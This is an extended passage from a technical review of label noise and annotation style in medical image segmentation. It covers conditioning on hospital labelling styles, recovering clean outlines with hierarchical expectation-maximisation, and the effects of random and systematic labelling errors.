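The researchers looked for trials with similar styles by comparing how far, and in which direction, training had moved each trial's scales and shifts from their starting values. Both relapsing-remitting trials grouped with secondary progressive A. Secondary progressive B grouped with primary progressive A and, more loosely, with primary progressive B. The two groups corresponded to different versions of the labelling software, not to types of disease.

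This is useful to anyone combining datasets. Pooling trials by disease would have put secondary progressive A and B together, although a network trained on A scored 0.10 lower on B. When Nichyporuk and colleagues instead pooled the three trials in the first group, without conditioning, Dice rose to between 0.792 and 0.794, higher than with any of the three alone.

Another experiment isolated the effect of the labels by using 500 patients from a single trial. The researchers deleted every lesion of 10 voxels or fewer from half of the labels, to imitate a hospital with a rule to ignore them. On unaltered labels, a network trained on both halves with no indication of which was which had a Dice score of 0.797, compared with 0.844 for a network trained on the unaltered half alone. The conditioned network scored 0.854. Its F1 score for small lesions was 0.784 in the unaltered style and 0.496 in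 the other, so changing the scales and shifts alone made it skip most of the small lesions it could otherwise find.

### Separate classes and style codes

Other designs reach the same goal differently. In *MultiTalent* (2023), Ulrich, Isensee and colleagues trained one network on 13 public CT datasets with conflicting definitions. For example, the outline of the aorta in one dataset overlaps the region labelled as heart in another. They treated each dataset's version of an organ as a separate class, let a voxel belong to several classes at once, and calculated the training error only for classes labelled in the scan's own dataset. Averaged over the datasets, Dice was about 0.01 higher than for networks trained on each dataset separately, with larger gains for cancers. According to *Comparison of Loss Functions for Robust Deep Learning-based Echocardiography Segmentation* (2026), a network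 called CoNeMOS instead adjusts the output of every layer, much as conditional instance normalisation does.

Labelling styles can also bias models built to show the range of expert opinion. In *That Label's Got Style*, Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied skin lesion images with three kinds of outline: tight ones from semi-automatic software, smoother ones from fully automatic software, and loose polygons that specialists traced by hand. A Probabilistic U-Net trained on all three overestimated lesion size by an average of 6,019 pixels in images of 65,536 pixels, because it had learned the looseness of the polygons as if it were medical opinion about the lesion's size.

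Discarding the loose outlines left only 62 for training, and the average excess was still 4,879 pixels. Zepf and colleagues then kept every outline and gave the network a code for each one's style. When they set the code to the tight style, the average excess fell to 311 pixels, though errors on individual images remained large. A second type of network did about as well with the tight outlines alone as with the style code, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

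### Whether a style deserves copying

Some labelling styles vary by doctor rather than by hospital. In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied radiotherapy after prostate removal, when no tumour is visible and doctors outline the region where cancer cells might remain. Four doctors at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas followed the same guideline, yet a network given the scan and the outline identified which of them had drawn it 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the network also saw the scan, it may have used differences between the doctors' patients as well as between their outlines.

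The researchers then compared the doctors' outcomes in 199 patients. They found no significant difference in cancer recurrence or severe side effects, and concluded that there was no compelling reason to make the outlines uniform. This is weak evidence that the styles are equally good. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in outcome, because only 37 patients had a recurrence, few had severe side effects, and the doctors' patients differed in cancer stage, hormone treatment and radiation dose.

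Some labelling habits probably matter. *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* reports that many local preferences may have little clinical effect, but that those for the parotid gland (a salivary gland) and the rectum would have a considerable effect. A model that reproduces a hospital's labelling style will also reproduce its mistakes.

### Recovering the lesion behind the labels

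Yan and colleagues therefore try to remove labelling styles. They used MRI scans of prostate lesions from three sources, with one expert outline per scan. Their method, hierarchical expectation-maximisation, assumes that each scan has an unobserved "clean" lesion outline and that the hospital's label is an error-prone copy of it.

The hospital's sensitivity, α, and specificity, β, describe how accurately it copies the true labels. STAPLE estimates the same quantities for each reader, but it needs several labels of one image. Here each image has only one, so the network's prediction takes the place of the other readers' labels.

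The method is hierarchical because it builds each sensitivity from three parts:

log(α / (1 − α)) = μ + a(site) + u(case)

The first term, μ, is the same for all sites. The second is how far the site differs from μ, and the third adjusts for how hard or easy the scan is. If μ is 0, an average site marks half of the lesion voxels on a typical scan, and a site with a = −0.4 marks 40% of them. Specificity has a similar formula. A penalty keeps the site and case terms close to zero unless the data support a larger value, so a few odd labels can't give a site an extreme rating.

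Training alternates two steps.

**E-step.** For each voxel, the method combines the network's current probability of lesion, π, with the hospital's label. The probability q that the voxel belongs to the clean outline is:

- if the hospital marked it: q = πα / (πα + (1 − π)(1 − β))
- if the hospital did not: q = π(1 − α) / (π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β)

The M-step trains the network for five passes through the data, with q as the target instead of the hospital's label. It then re-estimates the sensitivities and specificities by comparing the hospitals' labels with q.

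At the start, the network has not learned anything about lesions, so its predictions would be unreliable. Yan and colleagues therefore also train it on the original labels for the first five passes, gradually reducing the weight of those labels to zero.

Take a voxel to which the network gives a 0.6 probability of lesion, from a site with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99. If the hospital left it unmarked:

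q = 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 0.36 / 0.756 = 0.48

If the hospital marked it:

q = 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.24 / 0.244 = 0.98

An ordinary network would train towards 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. As with the cautious readers in the STAPLE example, a mark from this hospital is much stronger evidence than a missing one. At a site with a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability for the same unmarked voxel would drop to 0.13.

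### Results on unseen sites

Yan and colleagues trained on two of the sources and tested on the third, in all three combinations. The table gives mean Dice scores. The middle column shows the scores for a simpler version of the method, which estimates each site's sensitivity and specificity separately and without the penalty.

| Held-out source | Plain U-Net | Separate estimates per site | Hierarchical method |
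|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (London) | 0.255 | 0.240 | 0.281 |
| Site 2 (public dataset) | 0.247 | 0.249 | 0.279 |
| Site 3 (Miami) | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.327 |

The hierarchical method had the highest Dice at all three sites, and its lead over the others was statistically significant. HD95, which measures the distance between outlines, improved by 1.6 mm and 1.3 mm at the first two sites but worsened by 1.8 mm at the third. The simpler version did no better than the plain U-Net at site 1 and barely better at the other two, so modelling each site's errors was not enough without the hierarchy.

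The plain U-Net scored 0.386 at site 1 when its training data included other patients from that site, and 0.255 when it didn't. Yan and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that networks learn local drawing habits. It could also come from differences in scanners and patients, which their experiment doesn't separate from labelling. A source may also cover more than one hospital. The Miami scans came from several institutions, but the method gives them a single site-level sensitivity.

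### Adapting to a new hospital

A new hospital's labelling style is hard to reproduce because none has been recorded. *Causality matters in medical imaging* argues more broadly that annotation shift has no clear solution without assumptions about how the labels differ. Hospitals might have to relabel some of their data, but a new style takes few labels to learn.

Balagopal and colleagues tested their Dallas model on patients from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, where doctors followed the same guideline but drew smaller targets near the pubic bone. The model's Dice score on 30 test patients was 0.70. Automatic outlines of the bladder on the Mayo scans scored 0.94, so unfamiliar images were probably not the main problem. The researchers then kept the half of the network that analyses the scan and retrained the half that draws the outline, using 53 Mayo patients. Dice rose to 0.86, compared with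 0.83 for a network trained only on those 53 patients. One doctor had outlined 67 of the 83 Mayo patients, so much of the "Mayo style" may have been that doctor's own. A version trained to imitate that doctor reached 0.88.

Commercial software can also benefit from training on local data. In *Localized fine-tuning and clinical evaluation of deep-learning based auto-segmentation (DLAS) model*, Geng, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested a product at a Beijing hospital that outlines radiotherapy targets for rectal cancer. Its targets were on average 18% larger than the hospital's own. After further training on 60 local patients, they were 1% smaller. When the researchers repeated the test on patients from a different CT scanner, the error fell from 17% too large to 3% too small. Bladder outlines were already accurate and did not improve.

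Nichyporuk and colleagues needed even fewer labels. They trained a conditioned network on two trials, then adjusted only its scales and shifts with 10 labelled scans from a third. Dice on the third trial was 0.806 with the better of the two training styles and 0.834 after the adjustment. The true number of labels needed was probably higher, since they also set aside 100 labelled scans from the new trial for validation. The new trial's style was much like one of the two in the training data, which made the task easier.

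Tuning only the normalisation values may not be enough for tumours. *CLoPA* (2026), a study of adapting a general segmentation model to new tasks, reports mixed results with this method on the core of brain tumours and suggests that ambiguous edges require changes deeper in the network.

A hospital may not have the staff or computers to retrain anything. Nguyen, Balagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Prior guided deep difference meta-learner for fast adaptation to stylized segmentation*, built a network that takes example patients as input:

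1. A general model outlines the first few patients, and a doctor corrects the outlines.
2. The network converts each outline and its correction into numerical features, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over the patients.
3. For a new patient, it combines this average difference with the general model's outline to produce one in the doctor's style.

With three example patients, Dice rose from 0.79 to 0.84, from 0.72 to 0.78 and from 0.63 to 0.73 for three styles of prostate target that the network had not seen. The researchers had simulated those styles with simple rules, such as leaving out the seminal vesicles, and real habits are probably less regular. They point out that the method can learn only consistent differences. If a doctor's outlines vary at random, the network will average over the variation.

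*Pancakes* (2025) describes a model that needs no local labels. It generates several ways of dividing up an unfamiliar kind of image and applies each one consistently across a set of images. A hospital could in principle use the one closest to its own practice, but someone would still have to choose it.

### The size of the gains

Critics can fairly say that much of this modelling adds little. Conditioning improved scores by at most 0.010 over a separate network for each trial, and removing styles improved them by 0.015 to 0.033 over the plain U-Net, while scores for individual patients varied by about 0.1 around the mean. Even with these methods, Dice on prostate lesions at an unseen site was only about 0.3.

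Low scores on prostate lesions are partly due to disagreement between readers. Yan and colleagues cite a typical Dice of about 0.4 between two readers, which limits how well any model can score. The benefit of adapting to a hospital's labelling style also depends on how much the styles differ. It was small between trials labelled under similar protocols, but at the Mayo Clinic, where doctors drew a visibly different target, adaptation raised Dice by 0.16. Conditioning also let one network replace six. For a developer who would otherwise pool the data, the fair comparison is with pooling, over which the gains were up to 0.035.

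### A clean outline that nobody has seen

The more serious objection to removing styles is that Yan and colleagues tested their model against the held-out site's own labels, which they themselves describe as flawed. Suppose a hospital outlines only the inner half of each lesion's volume. A model that outlined the whole lesion perfectly would get a Dice score of 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, while one that also outlined only the inner half could score 1. A higher score at an unseen site therefore doesn't show that a model outlines lesions more accurately.

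Still, the method improved results at three sites whose labelling presumably differed, which would be surprising if it had only drifted towards one site's habits. Training on softened targets might also explain the gains, because it can make a network more robust whatever the labels are. Yan and colleagues tested a method that softens targets with the network's own predictions but ignores the site. It scored 0.263, 0.217 and 0.316 at the three sites, well below the hierarchical method at the first two.

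An error common to all three sites would still remain. The estimated sensitivities ran from 0.32 to 0.47, which would mean that hospitals left more than half of the lesion tissue unmarked. Either doctors outline prostate lesions far too small or the network's clean outline is too large, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. As Yao and colleagues point out, correcting consistent bias takes at least some trusted labels. For prostate lesions, these could come from tissue slides of surgically removed prostates, but Yan and colleagues report no comparison with such slides.

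## The case that imperfect labels are good enough

Adjudicating labels, collecting outlines from several readers and checking outlines against tissue slides all take expert time. Some researchers think most training sets don't need these steps. They argue that a network averages out many labelling errors, and that a fixed budget is often better spent on more images than on cleaner labels.

Expert time is scarce. *Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a radiologist would need over 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work, to label a dataset the size of DAP-Atlas, a collection of whole-body CT scans. That assumes an optimistic 10 minutes per outline. *Report Supervision* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a single 3D tumour outline at up to 30 minutes. It also describes a private set of 3,488 pancreatic tumour outlines that took eight radiologists five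 years and cost millions of dollars.

### When errors average out

Take one pixel, and let p be the probability that it is truly tumour, given what the image shows. Suppose readers miss a true tumour pixel at rate m and mark a healthy one at rate f. The probability that a reader labels the pixel as tumour is then:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A network trained with cross-entropy learns q, as Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) show in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*. The network normally marks the pixel as tumour if its output is at least 0.5. Setting q to 0.5 and solving for p gives the true probability at which it starts to mark tumour:

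p = (0.5 − f) / (1 − f − m)

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives the same formula for classification in general. The table shows the formula's results for some example error rates.

| Missed tumour pixels (m) | Healthy pixels marked (f) | True probability at the network's cut-off | Effect on the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | none |
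| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 | shrinks |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 | grows |

If readers mislabel tumour pixels and healthy pixels at the same rate, the errors don't shift the tumour edge that the network predicts, even when 40% of the labels are wrong. The edge can shift when the rates differ. Suppose the probability of tumour falls evenly from 1 to 0 across a 10 mm margin. If readers miss 30% of tumour pixels and never mark healthy pixels as tumour, the network places the edge 2.1 mm too far in.

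The shift matters much less where the image is clear. A pixel in the middle of the liver might have a true probability of 0.99, far above 0.71, so the network still marks it as liver. Lopsided errors therefore do the most damage along blurred edges, which are more common in tumours than in organs.

Natarajan and colleagues show that changing the cut-off on the network's output to (1 − m + f)/2 cancels the shift. For m = 0.3 and f = 0, the cut-off would be 0.35. To use this correction, a project team has to know the two rates or tune the cut-off on labels it trusts.

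### What the averaging argument assumes

The network needs enough images to learn q, because with few images it can memorise individual mistakes. The formula also treats m and f as constant, but Yao and colleagues describe errors that cluster along boundaries. Averaging out clustered errors takes many outlines, not just many pixels.

Outlining errors can change a shape even when they average out to zero. Nordström, Hult and Maki (2023), in *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation*, modelled a reader whose outline strays randomly from the true edge but is right on average. They proved that q, the probability that each pixel is labelled as part of the structure, is then a blurred copy of the true shape. Blurring leaves a long straight edge where it was, but it rounds off corners, fills in holes and erases thin parts.

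The network can miss small lesions entirely. If the outline's position varies with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each direction, q stays below 0.5 throughout any round lesion less than about 3 mm across. The network would leave out such a lesion even if every reader had marked it. About half of the brain metastases that only one of two readers found were about 3 mm across or smaller.

The formula also depends on training with cross-entropy. Many segmentation networks train on Dice loss instead, which is roughly 1 minus the Dice score, and nnU-Net combines the two losses. A network trained on Dice loss marks a pixel when q is more than half the best Dice score achievable against such noisy labels. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off on q is 0.4. With m = 0.3 and f = 0, the network then marks pixels whose true probability is above 0.57 instead of 0.71, so its outline shrinks less.

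Nordström and colleagues tested cross-entropy and Dice loss on CT scans of three organs, with simulated shaky-hand errors of four strengths. At the highest strength, mean Dice for the oesophagus, a thin tube, was 0.14 with cross-entropy and the usual cut-off, 0.31 with Dice loss, and 0.35 with cross-entropy and an adjusted cut-off. For the kidney, which is rounder and thicker, all three scores were between 0.69 and 0.71.

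Dice loss pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so a large region with a 45% chance of being tumour may count in full or not at all. Cross-entropy would give each voxel 0.45, and these values add up to the right expected volume. Bertels and colleagues found that Dice loss can bias volume estimates in tasks with a lot of uncertainty, such as outlining brain tissue damaged by a stroke.

### Networks trained on badly wrong labels

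In *Deep Neural Networks Learn Meta-Structures from Noisy Labels in Semantic Segmentation*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the averaging argument with extreme errors. They flipped each pixel's label with a probability of 0.45 in microscope images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside cells. A U-Net trained on the altered labels did almost as well as one trained on the originals.

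The formula predicts this, because the two error rates were equal. Another of their experiments shows that the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of how much they harm a network. Labels flipped with a probability of 0.49 produced a better network than labels assigned at random, although only about 31% of the random labels were wrong. The flipped labels were still slightly more likely to be right than wrong at every pixel, whereas the random ones contained no information about the image.

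Human readers don't make errors at random. When Luo and colleagues slightly thickened or thinned every label, the U-Net did worse. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (2021) likewise reports that networks tolerate errors with no consistent direction much better than consistent ones.

A network doesn't always become more accurate than its labels. In *Robustness study of noisy annotation in deep learning based medical image segmentation* (2020), the noisy training outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.87, and the network trained on them scored 0.82 on test images. The paper still describes this as robustness to some extent.

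### Seven sets of machine-made labels

Many large datasets now start from outlines drawn by software, and they contain the errors that come with them. Jaus and colleagues tested this kind of error by replacing the labels in four public sets of abdominal CT scans with pseudo-labels, which are outlines produced by a model. They used pseudo-labels from seven different models.

They trained one of the seven, nnU-Net, on each dataset in five rounds, so that it never labelled a scan it had been trained on. Five others were already trained: TotalSegmentator, which outlines most of the body's anatomy, and four sizes of STU-Net. The seventh, MedSAM, outlines whatever is inside a box, and they placed the boxes using the original labels.

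The table shows the mean Dice score between the pseudo-labels and the originals.

| Dataset | Scans | Organs | nnU-Net | TotalSegmentator | STU-Net, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORD | 100 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| AMOS | 200 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| CT-1K | 1,000 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 for all sizes |
| AbdomenAtlas | 5,200 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.86 |

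MedSAM, which works on one slice at a time, produced much worse outlines, scoring 0.73 on CT-1K, 0.57 on WORD and 0.39 on AbdomenAtlas.

The researchers then trained the same type of network for the same number of steps on every version of each dataset. They held back a fifth of the scans and scored each network against the original labels for those scans. Better labels generally produced better networks, but the gains shrank as the labels approached the originals. On WORD and AMOS, improving already good labels still helped considerably. On AbdomenAtlas, performance levelled off early, and Jaus and colleagues suggest that the number of scans made up for the imperfect labels.

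The plateau is weaker evidence for quantity than it looks. The four datasets differ in organs and labels as well as size, and the comparison did not include smaller samples of AbdomenAtlas. Software drafted AbdomenAtlas's original labels, and people mainly corrected those where the software's predictions were uncertain. A high score on this dataset therefore partly measures agreement with other software.

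In a second experiment, the researchers used pseudo-labels only for pre-training, the first stage of training. They then fine-tuned each network, meaning they continued training it, on one of two other datasets with clean labels. Most of the pre-trained networks did significantly better than a network trained only on the clean data, and doubling that network's training time did not close the gap.

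The quality of the pre-training labels made no clear difference, and even MedSAM's poor outlines were about as useful as the much better ones. Jaus and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a network the general structure of the body and that fine-tuning supplies the detail. They advise against extensive expert correction of very large pre-training datasets and recommend spending that effort on the fine-tuning dataset instead.

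The size of the pre-training dataset did not seem to matter either. Networks pre-trained on the 100 scans of WORD or the 200 of AMOS did about as well as those pre-trained on the larger AbdomenAtlas. This supports the claim that imperfect labels are good enough for pre-training, but not that more images are better. All the networks had the same amount of training, though, which may have hidden a benefit from the larger dataset.

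### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

Castelo, O’Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality versus quantity of training datasets for artificial intelligence–based whole liver segmentation*, compared a small, carefully labelled dataset with a larger, less carefully checked one. The small set had 244 CT scans with liver outlines that a specialist radiologist had drawn or approved. The larger set added 2,596 scans with outlines from sources such as trainees and early AI models. A radiologist reviewed only 65 of these, the ones on which a trained network and the existing outline disagreed most.

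Networks trained on the 244 carefully labelled scans and on all 2,840 scans had the same mean Dice score, 0.971, on 249 test scans. Their HD95 values were 2.98 mm and 2.87 mm respectively. The larger training sets had a small advantage when the researchers scored each slice separately. On 30 scans from outside the hospital, training on 710 mixed scans gave a mean slice score of 0.929, compared with 0.923 for the 244 carefully labelled scans. Increasing the training set from 710 scans to 2,840 did not improve this score further.

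Careful labels helped most when there were few scans. With 56 scans, mean Dice was 0.969 for careful labels and 0.961 for mixed ones, and HD95 was 3.6 mm versus 4.6 mm. The mixed set was the best of eight random samples, so the usual gap is probably wider. *Optimizing the Procedure of CT Segmentation Labeling* (2023) similarly found that label quality mattered more at first, but once it reached about 90%, adding more varied scans helped as much or more.

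The liver has a clear edge, and Castelo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tumours. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* (Helland, Bouget and colleagues, 2026) examines the much harder task of finding tumour left behind after brain surgery. A neurosurgeon graded the tumour outlines for 423 patients from two hospitals in Norway and Sweden, and rated about a third of the outlines as low quality.

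A network trained only on the good outlines reached a mean Dice score of 0.60, about 0.01 below a network trained on everything. Including the poor outlines did not lower scores on patients with good scans and good outlines. The poor third of the outlines did little harm but also added very little. Leaving out poor scans did more harm, because networks trained without them did badly on poor scans at test time. This supports collecting varied images, even low-quality ones.

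It is uncertain which outlines were poor, because a second neurosurgeon who graded the outlines for the 187 Swedish patients disagreed with the first on 54 of the outlines, giving a kappa of only 0.23. The network had already trained on a public set of scans from treated brain tumour patients, which may have made it less sensitive to the labels in the study.

### Cheap labels for tumours

Jaus and colleagues studied only organs, so their results don't show whether tumour models would tolerate the same errors. Bassi and colleagues offer a partial answer, using labels taken from the reports that radiologists already write. A language model extracts the number of tumours and each one's size and location. During training, the method penalises the segmentation network when the tumours it outlines don't match these details. The network also trains in the usual way on scans with outlines.

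The test patients came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. With 50 pancreatic tumour outlines, adding about 2,200 reports raised mean Dice from 0.38 to 0.49. With 344 outlines, the reports raised it from 0.51 to 0.59. Increasing the outlines from 50 to 344 without any reports raised mean Dice by 0.13, so about 300 careful outlines helped slightly more than 2,200 reports. The comparison is rough because the larger set of outlines also came with thousands of other scans. For kidney tumours, reports made almost no difference when there were only 50 outlines.

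Reports helped even when there were already many outlines. Bassi and colleagues added 28,295 reports of pancreatic tumours to 3,488 outlines that had taken five years to make. On scans from a Swiss hospital, the model then detected 80% of patients with tumours, up from 72%, with no increase in false alarms. Collecting and preparing the reports took about a month.

However, a report is imperfect in a different way from a badly drawn outline. "A 2 cm tumour in the head of the pancreas" is vague but usually correct. The method remained accurate with up to 10% of the tumour reports deliberately corrupted, which suggests that it can also tolerate some errors.

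Outlines drawn by a model helped less. The researchers had a model outline the tumours in the scans with reports, kept at most as many tumours as each report listed, and trained a second model on the result. With 344 careful outlines, this raised Dice from 0.51 to 0.56 and detection from 78% to 80%, but the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 88% to 78%.

### Models for direct use and small hospitals

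Jaus and colleagues accept that label quality is essential for a model that goes into use straight after training. Supporters of imperfect labels can reply that a project should pre-train on them and then fine-tune on a small, carefully labelled set. *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields* (2025) shows why the fine-tuning labels need that care. The study fine-tuned pre-trained networks on low-field MRI scans of infants, some of which had misaligned labels. Using only the labels that passed a manual review gave better results in nearly every case. Including those that failed introduced alignment errors that the pre-trained networks had not made.

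A small hospital doesn't have thousands of scans over which labelling errors can average out, but it can start from a network that someone else has trained. In *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, Li, Yuille and Zhou (2025) pre-trained networks on 9,262 CT scans with careful labels for 25 anatomical structures and software-made labels for seven types of tumour. These networks adapted to new tasks significantly better than earlier pre-trained ones. The hospital would still need its own labels for fine-tuning, and the liver results suggest that it should make them carefully because it would have few.

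Software can help experts decide which labels to check. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, trained a model to predict an outline's Dice score against a reference label. Its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the actual scores, and it cut the time to check each label by 70%. But it learned to judge quality from existing reference labels, so it would probably miss errors that those labels share.

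## Whether labelling errors are random or systematic, and what each does to a model

The argument that imperfect labels are good enough depends on the errors cancelling out. Random errors vary from case to case with no consistent direction, so a network can average them out over many labels, but systematic errors repeat in the same direction, and the network learns them.

The other three views also depend on whether errors are mostly random or systematic. Label fusion removes random errors but keeps any error that most readers share. Modelling a hospital's labelling style can work only if its labels differ consistently from those of other hospitals. People keep every reader's label to preserve real differences of opinion, but keeping accidental errors has no benefit.

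Most experiments on this question take good labels, damage them on purpose and train networks on the result.

### Damaged outlines of brain tumours

Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa (2019), in *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation*, used MRI scans of 285 patients with gliomas. They widened all the training outlines, narrowed all of them, or chose one or the other at random for each slice, by an amount that varied from slice to slice. They then scored each network against unaltered labels.

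The table shows the results for the strongest damage. Precision is the share of the network's outline that is tumour, and recall is the share of the tumour that the network marked. Recall divided by precision gives the network's volume as a proportion of the true volume, because the overlap between the two outlines cancels out.

| Training outlines | Dice | Precision | Recall | Volume relative to the truth |
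|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.96 |
| Widened or narrowed at random | 0.868 | little changed | little changed | little changed |
| Always widened | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 1.12 |
| Always narrowed | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.82 |

Consistent damage to the labels harmed the model more than random damage, which had almost no effect. The harm was clearer in the tumour volumes than in the Dice score. Always widening the outlines lowered Dice by only 0.019, but the network went from drawing tumours about 4% too small to about 12% too large.

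In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury tested more kinds of label error on two-dimensional slices of brain MRI. They warped each outline by moving a grid of control points by random distances. Movements of typically 2 pixels had no measurable effect, and movements of 20 pixels, far larger than any realistic error, lowered Dice by 4 to 6%. Shifting every outline 5 pixels in the same direction lowered Dice by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of their four networks.

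The random warps probably did less harm than real mistakes would. The software warped each label differently on every pass through the data, so the network trained on many distorted versions of each outline, centred on the correct one. Real datasets usually have one outline per image, and any mistake in it stays the same throughout training.

Removing the left half of every tumour outline is a consistent error, yet it lowered Dice by only 5 to 8%. The networks may have struggled to tell the left side of a tumour from the right, in which case similar tissue was labelled tumour half the time. They were trained on Dice loss, which favours marking tissue as tumour when its probability exceeds half the best achievable Dice score. Marking the whole tumour would score 0.67 against the half-outlines, so the cut-off would be 0.33, and tissue with a probability of 0.5 would still be marked. With cross-entropy,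 the output would settle near 0.5, the usual cut-off, and the same labels might do much more damage.

Vorontsov and Kadoury also gave some images the outlines that belonged to others, as happens when files get mixed up. This harmed the network far more than discarding the same images. Even a random mix-up mislabels tumour pixels far more often than healthy ones, because tumours fill a small part of each image. If 40% of images have the wrong outline and tumours cover 5% of each image, a tumour pixel loses its label 38% of the time, while a healthy pixel gains one only 2% of the time. By the formula for averaging out errors, a network trained with cross-entropy would mark a pixel as tumour only when its true probability of tumour was above 0.80.

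### Prostate outlines up to 10 mm out

LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, altered outlines of the prostate on MRI. A urologist had outlined the gland in 119 patients, split into 72 for training, 23 for validation and 24 for testing. For each slice of a training scan, software widened the outline, narrowed it or left it alone, with equal probability. The researchers made ten altered datasets, with changes of 1 to 10 mm, and trained a network on each. They did not alter the validation and test labels.

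They also produced 20 altered versions of each training outline and measured how well these agreed with each other, to imitate disagreement between readers.

| Size of the alteration | Dice between altered versions | Network's Dice on test scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| 1 mm | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| 3 mm | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 6 mm | 0.778 | 0.884 |
| 7 mm | 0.743 | 0.897 |
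| 10 mm | 0.654 | 0.856 |

With 10 mm errors, the network was far more accurate than one would expect from the agreement between its training labels. LaBella and colleagues conclude that errors of up to 5 mm do not meaningfully reduce performance. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the study had only 24 test patients and the network did better at 7 mm than at 6 mm.

The alterations had no consistent direction, so the 5 mm threshold applies only to random errors. Pixels just inside the true edge kept their label in two out of three slices, and pixels just outside were wrongly labelled in one out of three. A network that learned these frequencies would therefore put the edge in the right place with any probability cut-off between a third and two-thirds. With enough scans, it should lose no accuracy even at 10 mm, so the drop to 0.856 probably occurred because there were too few scans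 to average out the errors.

A hospital that always drew the edge of the prostate 5 mm too far out would do much more harm. A prostate of about 50 cm³ is roughly a sphere with a radius of 23 mm. If a network learned to draw it with a radius of 28 mm, its Dice score against the correct outline would be 2 × 23³ / (23³ + 28³), or 0.71, instead of the 0.90 in the experiment.

Real errors are also less independent than these, because a reader who misjudges the edge in one place is likely to misjudge it through much of the gland.

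### Random and systematic errors in the same network

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, compared random and systematic errors on 500 ultrasound images of the heart, labelled to show the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the left atrium. They introduced errors by leaving part of a structure unlabelled, moving its edge, or giving it another structure's label. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors always left the ventricle incomplete, always shrank the labels, or always merged the muscle with the ventricle.

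An ordinary U-Net lost accuracy only slowly as the share of random labelling errors rose. Systematic shrinking and merging of labels did more harm and left more images badly segmented. The network still performed reasonably well when the ventricle was always incomplete in the labels.

Islam and colleagues also tried to find and repair wrong labels during training. Their method measures how much each image's gradients, the signals that adjust the network, vary over five passes through the data. It flags images with unusually high variation, on the theory that wrong labels keep adjusting the network in conflicting ways. When a quarter of the labels had random errors, the method caught 86% of the incomplete labels, 97% of those with a moved edge and all of the merged ones. The more common approach, flagging images by their training error, caught 32%, 87% and 100%.

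The method then replaces each flagged label with the average of the network's recent predictions. For errors that moved an edge, the table shows how well the affected labels matched the originals, measured by Dice score.

| Share of labels with errors | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 12.5%, after repair | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25%, after repair | 0.75 | 0.72 |
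| 50%, after repair | 0.70 | 0.54 |

When half of the labels shared the same mistake, repair barely improved them, presumably because the network had learned the mistake and reproduced it in its predictions. Islam and colleagues call their high error rates a worst case, because annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of data. That may be true of careless slips, but a hospital's labelling rule affects all of its labels.

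### Doctors' habits in real labels

Researchers design simulated errors to be random or systematic, but real errors mix the two. In *Edge roughness quantifies impact of physician variation on training and performance*, Yan, Kehayias and colleagues (2024) studied outlines of the oesophagus that eight radiation oncologists in Boston had drawn for 394 patients during routine care.

The median length of oesophagus outlined was 21.3 cm for one doctor and 12.0 cm for another. Part of the difference came from stereotactic radiotherapy, which gives a few high doses to a small target. For this treatment, doctors often outline only the part of the oesophagus near the tumour. A network trained on all the outlines would receive contradictory labels for the same anatomy, so the researchers trained only on outlines longer than 18 cm.

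The doctors also differed in how far their outlines shifted sideways between neighbouring slices. The researchers measured this as edge roughness, the total curvature of the outline's edge seen from the front and the side, divided by its area. Physician 7's outlines had an average roughness of 0.106, compared with 0.099 and 0.097 for the two doctors who most often outlined the full length. A network trained on 36 of physician 7's outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.585, and one trained on 35 of physician 6's had a mean of 0.671.

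Drawing jagged outlines is a consistent habit, but the jumps have no consistent direction, so they are random errors. They still did harm because there were only 36 scans to average over. When a network was trained on seven doctors' outlines, leaving out physician 7's made no significant difference to mean Dice, but it cut the number of very poor results (Dice of 0.4 or less) from seven to four.

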